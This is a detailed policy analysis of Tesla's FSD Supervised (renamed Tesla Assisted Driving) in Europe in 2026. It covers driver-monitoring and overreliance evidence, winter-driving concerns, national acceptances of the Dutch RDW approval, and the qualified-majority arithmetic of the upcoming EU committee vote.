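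Psychologists were studying this problem long before cars could steer themselves. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer tick around a blank clock face and reported each double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge applied similar reasoning to industrial control rooms. She argued that automation leaves the operator with the hardest cases while taking away the practice needed to deal with them.

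Research on cars supports the same conclusion. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of drivers who used assistance systems for a month. Those whose cars could steer as well as control their speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The study was small, and its cars were much less capable than a Tesla with FSD Supervised, but it suggests that a test lasting a few days would miss much of the effect.

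On 31 March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent crash investigator, linked two fatal crashes to overreliance on assistance systems. It concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", according to the European Transport Safety Council. That conclusion concerns assistance systems in general and does not rule out that a better one could improve safety.

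Better software does not automatically make the combination of car and driver safer. If a system makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and drivers miss 1% of them, one error goes uncorrected. If an update cuts the errors to 10 but drivers now miss 10% because they have stopped expecting any, one error still goes uncorrected. If they miss only 5%, the update has halved the danger. The dispute is therefore about whether drivers' attention declines faster than the software improves, which neither side can settle by argument.

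Tesla's European collision figures and RDW's reports of no relevant incidents suggest that the combination worked well in the first months. But both measure outcomes, and serious crashes are rare enough that a slow decline in drivers' attention could go unnoticed for a long time. ETSC asked RDW to show that it had controlled overreliance "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". Comparing how often the same owners receive attention warnings in their first and sixth months would come close to showing this. Tesla presumably has the data, but neither it nor RDW has published such a comparison.

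Popa reported that in September a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers had been filmed asleep at the wheel. The number doesn't measure how common this is, because nobody knows how many drivers the people filming passed or how many sleeping drivers weren't filmed. The cases are also from the United States, where the monitoring differs from the European version. But if a driver stays asleep while the system is on, the monitor has failed at its main purpose, which is to detect closed eyes. RDW could address the concern for Europe by publishing how its tests dealt with drowsy drivers.

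Tesla tightened driver monitoring in Europe after pressure from France, Germany and other countries. According to Jakobi, attention warnings now come earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

The earlier warnings are the more useful of the two changes because they apply on every road, but Tesla has not published how much earlier they come. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in each extra second of warning. The rule on holding the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h adds little, because R171 already sets that limit on hands-free driving for other manufacturers. Few EU countries allow higher speeds, so the rule will matter most in Germany, where many motorways have no general speed limit.

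Neither change makes drivers hold the wheel or confirm a turn at a city junction.

### The name

Tesla launched FSD Supervised in Europe under the name Full Self-Driving, although RDW says a car with the system "is not self-driving". Nordic officials questioned whether the name could mislead drivers even with "Supervised" after it, according to EVMagz, which cited Reuters.

Steffen Bilger, the German transport minister, also called the name misleading. Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that by 7 October, Tesla had offered to change it and Bilger was backing fast EU-wide approval, for which Musk thanked him in German. Late the next evening, the name Tesla Assisted Driving appeared on the company's European websites, according to Schock (2026) in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*. Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent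 na kritiek* (2026) noted that the change followed years of criticism that Tesla had promoted the system too heavily as fully self-driving.

Tesla at first confirmed the change only on its websites. According to RDW, the November approval extended it to the in-car display, the manual and all other information for the driver. The display matters more than the websites because owners see it on every trip.

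Changing the name was a small concession, because Tesla had already used the name Tesla Assisted Driving on its Chinese website in May (Matta, 2026, *Tesla FSD*). It was still worth making, since a name affects what people expect before they have used the system. After a few weeks, though, drivers will judge the car by how it drives, and they may come to trust one that handles every junction on the way to work, whatever Tesla calls the system.

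European customers can also still hear the claims Tesla makes to other audiences. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that the supervised system was seven times safer than a human driver and that the next goals were ten times and eventually a hundred times. According to Matta, Musk gave no evidence for this at the meeting. The renaming does not address claims like these, which encourage the same overconfidence as the old name.

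### Ice and snow

Nordic regulators also asked how the system handles icy roads. It has to use its cameras to see through falling snow and find the edge of the road when snow covers the markings. It also has to judge in advance how much grip the car has.

On smooth ice, a car may brake at only about 1 m/s², compared with 7 m/s² on a dry road. From 50 km/h, it then needs nearly 100 metres to stop after the brakes go on, instead of 14. Ice reduces cornering grip just as much. On a roundabout with a 20-metre radius, a car reaches R171's cornering limit at 28 km/h, but on ice it could start to slide at about 16 km/h. A system that corners as fast as a confident driver in summer has to corner much more slowly in winter, and it has to slow down before the bend.

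Neither Tesla nor RDW has published winter test results that answer the question. RDW's tests spanned two winters and, it says, included "extreme" weather, so they may well have included ice, but its explanation doesn't mention any. Tesla drove its fixed city routes between June and November, no farther north than Copenhagen, and published results for rain but not for snow. The collision figures for European customers stop at the end of August.

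Finland nevertheless accepted the Dutch approval on 10 November, at the start of winter, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Traficom treats the driver's active monitoring and intervention as the main safeguard. That is reasonable when the car hesitates at a snowy junction, because the driver has time to take over, but less so when the car enters an icy bend too fast, because a driver who takes the wheel in mid-slide may not be able to regain control. None of the changes made public this autumn concerns winter driving. Drivers in the Nordic countries will now produce the missing evidence, and a separate count of winter collisions there would be more useful than another total for all of Europe.

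### Investigations in the United States

When ETSC wrote to ministers in June, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, had two investigations open into the American version of the software. The first, opened in October 2024 after crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog, concerned the system's failure to warn drivers when something impaired its cameras. The second, opened a year later, concerned cars that ran red lights.

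On 24 June the NTSB began a separate investigation after a Tesla Model 3, reportedly in self-driving mode, crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. At about the same time, according to ETSC, news emerged that Tesla had settled a lawsuit by the daughter of a woman who died in 2023 after a Tesla in FSD mode hit her. Neither the settlement nor the open investigation establishes that the software was at fault.

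ETSC asked whether RDW had examined the American problems and whether Tesla had resolved them in the European version. RDW didn't address the investigations in its June explanation. Its general warning against comparing the American and European versions doesn't make the investigations irrelevant, because how much each investigation matters in Europe depends on what caused the problem.

In Tesla's own tests in six European cities, the car failed about one traffic-light test in 40. It may not have run a red light each time, but the results show that traffic lights were a weak point in European cities too. Regulators can therefore ask about the problem without relying on an American investigation. Running red lights in America may be a fault of a particular software version or of training on American traffic lights, and either could be absent in Europe.

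Impaired cameras are more likely to be a problem in both the United States and Europe. Tesla relies mainly on cameras in both places, and low sun can blind a camera in Denmark as easily as in Arizona. The European software might detect the problem sooner and warn the driver, but Tesla or RDW would have to show that it does. The NTSB's finding on overreliance applies most readily to Europe because it concerns how drivers behave.

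ETSC also pointed to mistakes in Europe. Dutch drivers have filmed the car crossing solid lane lines. The Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, but Denmark still accepted the approval. It is unclear from these observations how often such errors happen, and RDW has not said whether it would count crossing a solid line as a relevant incident.

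### No European crash investigator

The EU has no equivalent of the NTSB or NHTSA. If a Tesla with the system on killed someone in Belgium, the Belgian authorities could investigate, but ETSC says no independent European body would examine what the crash meant for the system's use in other countries. ETSC also says it is unclear who would lead a technical investigation, whether other governments or the public would learn of the crash, and how the findings would be shared.

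ETSC wants governments to treat such crashes more like aviation accidents. Every car with the same software version may make the same error at the same bend, whereas a human driver's error is limited to one person. One thorough investigation could therefore prevent many crashes, if the findings reach everyone who uses the software.

A Swiss representative asked at a Commission working group on 1 July whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that accept its approval. RDW answered that if a situation arose in such a country, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it. RDW did not promise an independent investigation or a published report in that answer.

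The gap in independent crash investigation is smaller in some countries than ETSC suggests in its letter. The Netherlands, for example, has an independent Safety Board that can investigate road crashes and has studied driving automation, but its remit is national. Across the EU, RDW has the most data on the system and knows it best, but RDW also approved it. A finding that the system was defective could mean that RDW had made a mistake. In the United States, the NTSB can criticise both the carmaker and the regulator because it neither approves cars nor writes the rules for them. Tesla's changes this autumn could not have fixed this problem, because only governments can create an independent investigator.

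### The changes the Commission still wants

Negotiations continued after the November changes. On 10 November, a week after RDW announced them, the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes for the EU procedure. According to Matta, the Commission wrote on 27 November that the system still needed modifications to remove safety concerns. Jakobi, who reported the letter on 2 December, wrote that all parties considered further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

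The Commission did not publish the letter on its website, and neither report identifies the modifications. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission made new demands or was referring to the changes on the Dutch list.

The second explanation seems more likely. If all the parties agreed that changes were necessary, the Netherlands was presumably among them, and it had just submitted some. Jakobi also lists the earlier warnings and the rule on holding the wheel above 130 km/h among changes already made, but accounts of what RDW approved on 3 November don't mention them, so they may have come from the later list. France, which had complained loudly about driver monitoring, announced its support a week after the date of the letter. It probably wouldn't have done so if it had expected a major safety problem to remain. According to Claims Journal, it did ask Tesla for closer monitoring of the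 system's deployment on French roads and a quick response to feedback from drivers there.

If the Commission did want something new, it could still have asked for many other changes. The changes made public by early December concern speed, the timing of warnings, holding the wheel at very high speeds, and the name. They leave most of Tesla's April requests intact, including hands-free turns in towns, manoeuvres that begin during a warning, and harder cornering.

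## Which countries accepted the Dutch approval and which held back

Eleven EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval by 6 December 2026, so Tesla could offer FSD Supervised in twelve of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands. Published totals differ mainly because some include the Netherlands and others don't. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) names all twelve. On 4 December, Claims Journal wrote of the Netherlands and "nearly a dozen other countries", which fits eleven acceptances.

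Older totals fit the same sequence. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) names Lithuania as the first country to accept and dates Estonia's decision to 29 May. Belgium and Denmark had followed by 12 June, when ETSC wrote to the ministers of the remaining countries. Later totals mostly include the Netherlands: six in Herger's *Slovenia Becomes the 6th European Country to Approve Tesla’s FSD* (2026), 10 in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Assisted Driving Clears Latvia, Now Approved in 10 European Countries* (2026), 11 in Herger's *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (2026), published after Finland's decision, and 12 in Herger's *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla’s FSD* (2026). Claims Journal's count of seven on 8 October excludes it.

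| Country | Date of acceptance (2026) | Authority and circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Before 29 May | First country to accept | ETSC |
| Estonia | 29 May | Estonian Transport Administration, relying on the Dutch approval | ETSC |
| Denmark | Between 29 May and 12 June | One of four acceptances by 12 June | ETSC |
| Belgium | Between 29 May and 12 June | Flanders had authorised a test programme in May | ETSC |
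| Slovenia | By 10 September | Relied on the Dutch tests | Herger |
| Czechia | Between 10 September and 8 October | One of seven acceptances by early October | Claims Journal |
| Croatia | Between 10 September and 26 October | One of nine acceptances by late October | Herger |
| Slovakia | Between 10 September and 26 October | One of nine acceptances by late October | Herger |
| Latvia | By 26 October | Tesla announced the decision on X | 24/7 Wall St. |
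| Finland | 10 November | Traficom, after its own examination | EconoTimes |
| Italy | By 20 November | First of the EU's largest countries to accept | Prior |

If the table gives a date range for a country, that country was missing from a count on the first date and must have accepted by the second. For example, Croatia and Slovakia are on Herger's list of eleven countries. Only Finland joined between the 26 October count of ten and that list, so Croatia and Slovakia must have been among the ten.

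None of these reports mentions a country adding a condition for its own territory. Nine of the eleven countries accepted before RDW approved the lower speed offset on 3 November, so they allowed a system that drivers could still set to exceed the limit by 50%. The last few of the nine may have known that Tesla had offered to reduce the offset. Only Finland and Italy accepted after RDW approved the change.

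### Tests, bills and promises

Greece appears in early reports but not in the later counts. Its transport ministry announced on 20 May that it would bring forward a bill to recognise the Dutch certificate, which is only a step towards acceptance. Article 39 requires only a written notice to RDW, so it is unclear why Greece wanted a law. One possible reason is that a country whose traffic law requires drivers to hold the wheel might have to change that rule first. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, checked Finnish law for such conflicts and found none.

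Belgium accepted the Dutch approval. In a separate decision in May, the Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, authorised about 5,000 kilometres of tests in Flanders. That distance is enough to see how the car handles Flemish junctions and cycle paths, but far too short to estimate how often it crashes, since an ordinary European Tesla driver would have about a 1 in 300 chance of a collision over the same distance.

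Accepting the Dutch approval also doesn't commit a country to a particular vote on EU-wide authorisation. Traficom said so explicitly in November, according to BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland*, a summary of Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). Prior's headline, which puts Tesla "three EU votes short", is therefore misleading, because it counts twelve national decisions as votes already cast. Germany and France, by contrast, declared support for EU-wide authorisation without accepting the Dutch approval, so neither had opened its roads to the system.

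### Lithuania and Estonia

Lithuania accepted the Dutch approval within seven weeks, and Tesla owners there already had the system by 29 May. Estonia's Transport Administration recognised the Dutch safety approval that day, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised Approved in Estonia as Europe Rollout Gains Pace* (2026).

The administration argued that recognition supports innovative technology that can improve road safety. It also pointed out that Estonia has allowed self-driving and remotely operated vehicles since 2017, as Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla's self-driving system for its roads* reported. That experience is less relevant than it sounds, because FSD Supervised relies on an ordinary owner to keep watching the road, while a remote operator is paid to watch and a self-driving vehicle doesn't need its passenger to watch.

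Neither account mentions Estonian road tests. Relying on another authority is defensible for a country of about 1.4 million people, and EU type-approval normally works that way. But a country that accepts a provisional approval within weeks has little time to question the Dutch file before its drivers start using the system, although it can still raise objections in the committee. ETSC objected to the pace of these decisions.

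### Finland's examination

Finland took seven months over the same decision. In June, Traficom (2026) described in detail what it was examining. It saw little urgency because only about 6,500 Finnish cars, or 0.24% of the passenger cars on the road, could use the system. Traficom also confirmed that the approval covers only Teslas with the latest generation of hardware, and that Tesla had not started a procedure for older cars.

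Traficom's overall view was positive. It wrote that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. Tesla's own drivers had been testing in Finland for several years under permits from the agency. Most of Traficom's questions were about what happens when the software makes a mistake and an ordinary driver has to correct it.

Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, explained that a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs an extra step to take over, because they must first grip the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that makes this harder. If the extra step takes one second at 80 km/h, the car travels 22 metres before the driver can begin to steer. Traficom also noted that where the system reacts faster than a person, the driver has to anticipate errors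 rather than wait to see them. Tesla warns owners in its manual that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres.

Traficom was also concerned about overtaking on two-way roads. Many Finnish main roads have bends and hills that block the view, and according to Tesla's manual, the system doesn't work optimally on roads with sharp curves. The system is nonetheless programmed to overtake there. A Tesla doing 100 km/h that has to gain 60 metres on a lorry doing 80 km/h needs about 11 seconds to pass it and covers 300 metres in that time. An oncoming car at 100 km/h covers another 300, so the Tesla needs about 600 metres of clear road when it pulls out. Neither the cameras nor the driver can see that far over the crest of a hill. Motorway tests provide little evidence about this risk because motorways have no oncoming traffic, and most city tests also provide little.

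On the speed offset, Traficom accepted that drivers need some flexibility when the car misreads a limit, but it noted that the setting also allows deliberate speeding. "Speeding is very common in Finland," Juhola said, so the agency assumed that drivers would often use the offset this way.

Traficom also raised some questions that had received little attention elsewhere. Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular condition inspections, so the agency examined whether the Dutch assessment had accounted for worn cars. It was also still considering cars with modifications such as lowered suspension or unusual tyre sizes. Tests on well-kept cars would provide little information about either group.

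Finland's transport agency, Traficom, accepted the approval on 10 November, after Tesla had changed the name and the speed controls. These changes were part of its reason for moving ahead of the EU vote, according to Pasanen (2026), in *Teslan ajaminen rattiin koskematta on nyt sallittua Suomessa*. EconoTimes reported that the agency also wanted customers to be able to learn the system before the most difficult winter conditions. Much of northern Finland already has snow by mid-November. Traficom thought Tesla had developed the system to cope with winter, although snow, slush or dirt on the cameras could limit it, according to Karlsson (2026), in *Ett steg närmre självkörande Tesla i EU*.

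The published changes partly answer the question Traficom raised in June about speed, but they don't answer its other questions. The agency may have settled those in its talks with RDW and Tesla, though reports of the decision don't explain how it resolved the problems of overtaking and of retaking the wheel. Traficom did insist that the driver is responsible, including for speeding fines. Police in the northern city of Oulu said they might start watching Tesla drivers a little more closely.

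Finland's examination was still more useful to outsiders than a quick acceptance would have been, because it identified specific situations that anyone can look for in later crash data, whereas RDW had published mostly totals. Finland had 8,000 to 9,000 compatible cars by November, so that data may take a while to accumulate.

### Italy, Germany and France

Italy accepted the approval in November. It has about 59 million people, more than the ten countries that accepted earlier combined. Neither Herger nor Prior reports the Italian government's reasons, but RDW had already approved the lower speed offset and the new name, which may have made the decision easier.

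Germany, by contrast, had not accepted the Dutch approval when its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, spoke at a conference in Berlin on 6 October, Stan noted. Bilger said that an EU-level agreement made sense and that Germany would look at what it could do alone if that failed. Acting alone would be useful if the EU vote kept being delayed, but less so after a rejection, which would invalidate the national approvals already granted.

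Bilger had met Tesla in September to discuss technical details and liability. According to his ministry, the two sides agreed that the system should be allowed to exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, and Germany then argued for that figure in Brussels. Stan's account doesn't mention any agreement on liability, which is the harder subject. Drivers who are responsible for a car's mistakes have good reason to ask who pays when one happens too fast to correct. Bilger's stated aim was to let Tesla drivers use assisted driving across the EU "as quickly as possible", so Germany's objections were about the terms of the approval.

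France changed its position the most. Its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, rejected the system in July, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026). The government objected over speed and driver monitoring, and Claims Journal reported that it opposed the system "in its then-current form". In September, France announced that it would run its own tests. On 4 December, Tabarot said that France would vote in favour, while his ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

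Claims Journal's report of the announcement gives no results from the French tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests reassured the government or Tesla's changes were enough by themselves. Test results from a government that had opposed the system would be the most persuasive evidence yet from any authority other than RDW. But if France relied mainly on the changes, its support shows that Tesla met France's terms on speed and monitoring, and adds little to what is known about hands-free turns in towns.

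France had little reason to accept the Dutch approval separately when the committee might vote eleven days later. Even a favourable vote would only permit Tesla to offer the system in France. Loupia pointed out that the company would choose when to switch it on and in which cars.

Countries that held back seem to have won more concessions from Tesla than those that accepted early. Claims Journal attributes the tighter monitoring and the lower speed offset to pressure from France, Germany and other European countries. Accepting early gives a country's drivers the system sooner but gives up some of its government's bargaining power. Germany and France had a lot of bargaining power because Tesla could hardly win an EU vote if both opposed it.

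### Sweden and the speed offset

Sweden's objection was narrower than France's and may be harder to satisfy. Sweden and Norway both raised concerns about the speed offset in June, according to EVwire's *Finland may approve Tesla FSD Supervised before EU vote*. Norway is outside the EU and has no vote. *Finland May Approve Tesla FSD Before EU's October Decision*, a blog post from the accessory seller Basenor, says the Swedish transport authority formally recommended rejection unless Tesla removed the feature. The post is a weak source for an official position, but it agrees with ETSC's June report that Sweden might oppose the system over speed limits.

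If Basenor is right, the cut to 10% doesn't meet the demand, because the feature still exists. The reset to zero at every start comes closer to meeting it. On 25 November, three weeks after RDW approved both changes, Prior still listed Sweden among the countries withholding support. That list may not have reflected Sweden's position by then, since it also included France, which declared its support nine days later.

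Tests in Belgium suggest that the Swedish concern about speeding extends beyond drivers who choose to speed. The advocacy group Johanna.be recorded speeds as much as 50% above the legal limit when it tested the system, according to Prior. Claims Journal reported on 25 September, presumably about the same tests, that the system often misreads speed limits. Prior says the result contradicts Tesla's September agreement to a 10% margin. But if the tests took place before the Claims Journal report, the cars still had the old setting, and the result doesn't show that Tesla broke the agreement.

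The misread signs are more troubling, because a cap on the offset applies to the limit the car has detected. If the car reads 70 km/h on a street where the limit is 50, a 10% offset allows it to drive at 77, which is 54% above the real limit. With no offset it would still drive at 70, so reducing or removing the offset does little about these errors. Either Tesla has to make the car read signs better, or the driver has to notice the mistake.

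### Tesla's campaign for approval

In October, Reuters reported that Tesla had pressed regulators directly, sent them its own safety research and used social media to mobilise supporters. The investigation, which Claims Journal carried, drew on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and authorities in the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Italy and Switzerland.

After the Dutch approval, Tesla asked other countries whether they would follow. EVwire, citing an earlier Reuters story, reported that Finland was one of them. Tesla also discussed the system at a higher level, with Bilger, before Germany declared its support. Such contacts are not unusual for a carmaker that needs approval in 27 countries, and Article 39 encourages them by letting each government accept the approval on its own. Tesla also encouraged owners to send messages to regulators, which was less usual, and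 its own policy manager conceded that such messages rarely help.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions about its research or its dealings with regulators. Its public case for urgency depends on its safety claims. If the system prevented as many deaths as Tesla says, every month of delay would lead to avoidable deaths, but Tesla's studies provide no evidence that it does. RDW responded that it assesses systems from all manufacturers "objectively and independently".

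The original headline in Claims Journal says the pressure "is working", and the article credits the strategy with winning the Dutch approval. The concessions in the emails show only that Tesla influenced how RDW carried out its review. The claim that RDW would otherwise have refused the approval is an inference.

The link between the campaign and the other countries' decisions is weaker still. Tesla corresponded with authorities in Denmark, Estonia and Italy, which accepted, and in Sweden, which did not. Finland heard from Tesla in the spring but took until November to decide. Countries that accepted quickly had other reasons, including trust in the Dutch tests and a wish to appear open to new technology. Germany and France acted after Tesla had offered or made changes, which suggests they influenced Tesla at least as much as Tesla influenced them.

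Pressure on RDW could nonetheless have had effects far beyond the Netherlands. Claims Journal reported that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote. According to Reuters, the Netherlands had also advocated adoption across the EU since its approval. The procedure partly requires this, because a country that approves a system under Article 39 must also seek authorisation for it. But it means RDW is no longer a neutral party, even though other regulators rely on its tests. If RDW missed a weakness in the system, a country that accepted the approval based on the Dutch file would probably have missed it too.

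## The EU committee vote and what each result would do

The governments that relied on RDW's tests and those that doubted them have to reach a single decision in the TCMV. The committee had not voted by 6 December 2026, but the draft agenda for its 15 December meeting listed Tesla's case "with possible vote", according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026).

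### How the committee decides

The Commission first drafts an implementing act, a decision that applies an existing EU law. This one would authorise EU-wide approval of FSD Supervised. Under Article 39, the draft must go through the "examination procedure" set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. Each member state sends a representative, and Traficom represents Finland.

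The chair normally has to send out the draft at least 14 days before the meeting, which meant by 1 December for a meeting on 15 December. Jakobi wrote on 2 December that the Commission was still preparing the draft. That report may have been out of date, and the chair can shorten the period "in duly justified cases", but a late draft would give a hesitant government a good reason to ask for more time. Members can propose amendments until they vote, and the chair can present new versions.

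A positive opinion needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must then adopt the draft. A negative opinion needs the same majority against the draft, and the Commission may then not adopt it. If neither side reaches the majority, the result is "no opinion". Article 83(2) of the vehicle-approval regulation then forbids the Commission to adopt the draft, although in many other fields it still could.

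An abstention counts towards neither majority. The abstaining state still counts as one of the 27, and its population still counts in the total, so for Tesla an abstention is as harmful as a vote against. A government with doubts can therefore help block the system without openly opposing it. But if the chair asks for votes in writing instead of at a meeting, members who stay silent count as agreeing. Any member can normally stop a written vote by asking for a meeting, which the chair must then call.

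Opponents can block a positive opinion with 13 states, which leaves only 14 in favour, or with states that have more than 35% of the EU's population, about 158.3 million people. Under the EU treaty, a minority that relies on population must include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy could not block a decision by themselves, even though they have 47% of the EU's people. Germany and France, with 34%, would have needed two partners with a little over six million people together, such as Ireland and Cyprus. That explains much of the influence the two governments had over Tesla while they withheld their support.

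### Which votes are still missing

The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, sets the population figures for these votes once a year from Eurostat data. Its *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives a total of 452,162,974 people for 2026 and a 65% threshold of 293,905,933.

The first row of the table assumes that every country that has accepted the Dutch approval votes for EU-wide authorisation. Each of the last four rows adds one country to the fourteen in the third row.

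| Countries in favour | States | Population | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands and the eleven countries that accepted its approval | 12 | 129.8 million | 28.7% |
| These and Germany | 13 | 213.3 million | 47.2% |
| These, Germany and France | 14 | 282.0 million | 62.4% |
| The fourteen and Portugal | 15 | 292.7 million | 64.7% |
| The fourteen and Romania | 15 | 301.0 million | 66.6% |
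| The fourteen and Poland | 15 | 319.5 million | 70.7% |
| The fourteen and Spain | 15 | 331.1 million | 73.2% |

With Germany and France in favour, Tesla is one state and 11.9 million people short. Only Spain, Poland or Romania could fill that gap alone. Portugal, the next largest, would bring the count to 15 states but leave Tesla about 1.2 million people short.

Tesla doesn't need any of those three, because any two of Portugal, Sweden, Greece, Hungary and Austria would also be enough. Bulgaria and Ireland together would fall about 47,000 people short of the threshold, so they would need a third country, which could be as small as Malta. Sweden's vote alone cannot decide the outcome, even if it still objects to the speed offset.

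Claims Journal called France's support "crucial", which the population figures mostly confirm. Without France, Tesla would have been 80.6 million people short, more than the combined population of Spain and Romania. It could still have made up the difference, but only with both Spain and Poland or with many smaller countries.

Germany's support dates from 6 October, when its transport ministry announced that it had settled technical and liability questions with Tesla (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). France declared its support on 4 December. Both governments could still change their minds if they disliked something in the draft.

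The larger uncertainty is whether every country that accepted the approval for its own roads would also vote for it in the committee, as the first row assumes. They are not bound to do so. If Finland abstained, for example, the fourteen would become thirteen, and adding Spain would still leave Tesla one state short, regardless of Spain's population. If Italy abstained, Tesla would be two states and 71.6 million people short. Spain and Poland together could fill that gap, but Spain and Romania have too few people.

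Newer population figures barely change the result, and the gap remains about 12 million. According to Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026), France had 69.1 million people at the start of the year, slightly above the Council's figure, and Italy had 58.9 million, slightly below the Council's figure. The Council will replace its figures on 1 January, so a vote in 2027 would use slightly different ones.

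### The meetings so far and Tesla's forecasts

RDW presented its approval at the committee's 117th session on 5 May. Officials raised safety concerns, but no vote was due that day, although the headline of EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* describes the committee as holding one back because of those concerns. Regulators in Sweden, Finland and Estonia had told Reuters that they would study the material from the meeting before deciding, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

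The committee discussed the system again on 30 June, also without a vote. Traficom expected one in October, but October passed without it.

The next meeting moved twice. RDW first gave the date as 1 December, and the Flemish transport ministry later said 7 December. On 25 November, a Commission spokesperson told Reuters that it would take place on 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The Commission gave no reason for the delays. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes to the system on 10 November, so the officials may have needed more time to examine it. The agenda for 15 December is the first to mention a vote on Tesla's system, which is some evidence that the Commission thinks the case is nearly ready.

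Musk was right in April to expect an EU review in May. Tesla also forecast possible approval during the summer, but even if everything goes well on 15 December, approval will come nearly three months after summer ended. Some Wall Street analysts were similarly optimistic, projecting a widespread European rollout within months.

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk forecast EU approval before the end of the month (EconoTimes, *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December*, 2026). This is possible but leaves little room for delay. The committee would have to approve the draft by the required majority on 15 December, and the Commission would then have 16 days, including the Christmas holidays, to adopt it. The Commission must adopt a draft that receives a positive opinion, but the procedure sets no deadline. If the committee voted in favour in December and formal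 authorisation followed in January, few customers would care that it came slightly later than Musk forecast.

### If the Commission authorises the system

Authorisation would make separate national acceptances unnecessary. Article 39, which covers exemptions for new technologies or concepts, requires the EU-wide approval to be valid for at least 36 months. If the Commission adopted the decision in December 2026, the approval would last until at least December 2029. Authorities could still act against dangerous cars during that time, because the same regulation covers the surveillance of vehicles already on the market.

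The Commission can attach restrictions. Article 39 mentions a maximum number of vehicles "in particular", so other restrictions appear possible. A limit on numbers would suit an experimental lorry better than software that Tesla can send to every compatible car it has sold. Limiting hands-free turns and lane changes to motorways would address the main safety objection far more directly, but it would remove most of what distinguishes Tesla's system from BMW's. Jakobi's account of the draft doesn't mention any restrictions.

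Authorisation would also require the Commission, under Article 40, to "immediately" take steps to adapt the rules from which it had granted an exemption. Because R171 is a UN regulation, the Commission would have to propose amending it in Geneva. Once the amendment was in place, any restrictions on Tesla's approval would end. If the rules had not changed before the approval was due to expire, the Netherlands could ask the Commission to extend it, which would require another committee procedure.

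The Commission can propose an amendment but cannot impose it. Before the EU votes in the world forum, the Council must agree the EU's position, as it did for the March 2026 session in a decision published on EUR-Lex. Other countries that apply the UN rules also have a say, and the United Kingdom and Japan had already expressed a wish to pause work on the rules for assisted driving, according to ETSC. Article 40 also does not require the proposal to copy every exemption. The Commission could propose allowing hands-free turns in towns but require stricter driver monitoring than Tesla's, or it could leave out manoeuvres that begin during a warning.

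Until an amendment took effect, other carmakers would gain nothing directly. A rival that wanted to offer hands-free turns in towns would have to apply separately under Article 39, with its own evidence.

### If the draft fails

Under Article 39, the national approvals lapse six months after the Commission adopts an implementing act "to refuse to grant" the authorisation. A draft to grant the authorisation that doesn't win enough votes is not such an act, but press reports tend to treat a failed vote as a refusal. Claims Journal wrote that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals, and Jakobi that they would lapse six months after the draft failed.

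To refuse approval, the Commission would have to put a draft refusal through the same procedure, where the draft would normally need the same qualified majority. Traficom describes the committee as approving or rejecting an application by a weighted qualified majority, which is consistent with this reading.

A refusal is unlikely for now. If the twelve countries that allow the system vote with Germany and France, the remaining 13 states would be too few for a negative opinion on the authorisation or a positive one on a refusal. The worst result Tesla could expect on 15 December would then be no opinion. The Dutch approval and the eleven acceptances would stay in force, because a provisional approval lasts until the Commission adopts a decision.

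If the committee delivered no opinion and the Commission considered the decision necessary, the chair could either bring an amended draft back to the committee within two months or send the original to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also consists of member state representatives and uses the same majority, but if it delivers no opinion, the Commission may still adopt the draft. FSD Supervised could therefore, in principle, win EU-wide authorisation without the support of 15 states or 65% of the population.

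The European Commission (2016) described referral to the appeal committee as "a rather exceptional step". After a referral, the Commission usually adopts the draft. In 2018, the appeal committee considered 12 drafts and delivered no opinion on any, and the Commission adopted 11, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU lawmaking. Those drafts all concerned health and consumer policy, so they are only a rough guide to a decision about a car. The preamble to the 2011 regulation also commits the Commission, on particularly sensitive subjects, to avoid going against a predominant view in the appeal committee. With 14 states in favour, opponents could hardly claim to hold the predominant view.

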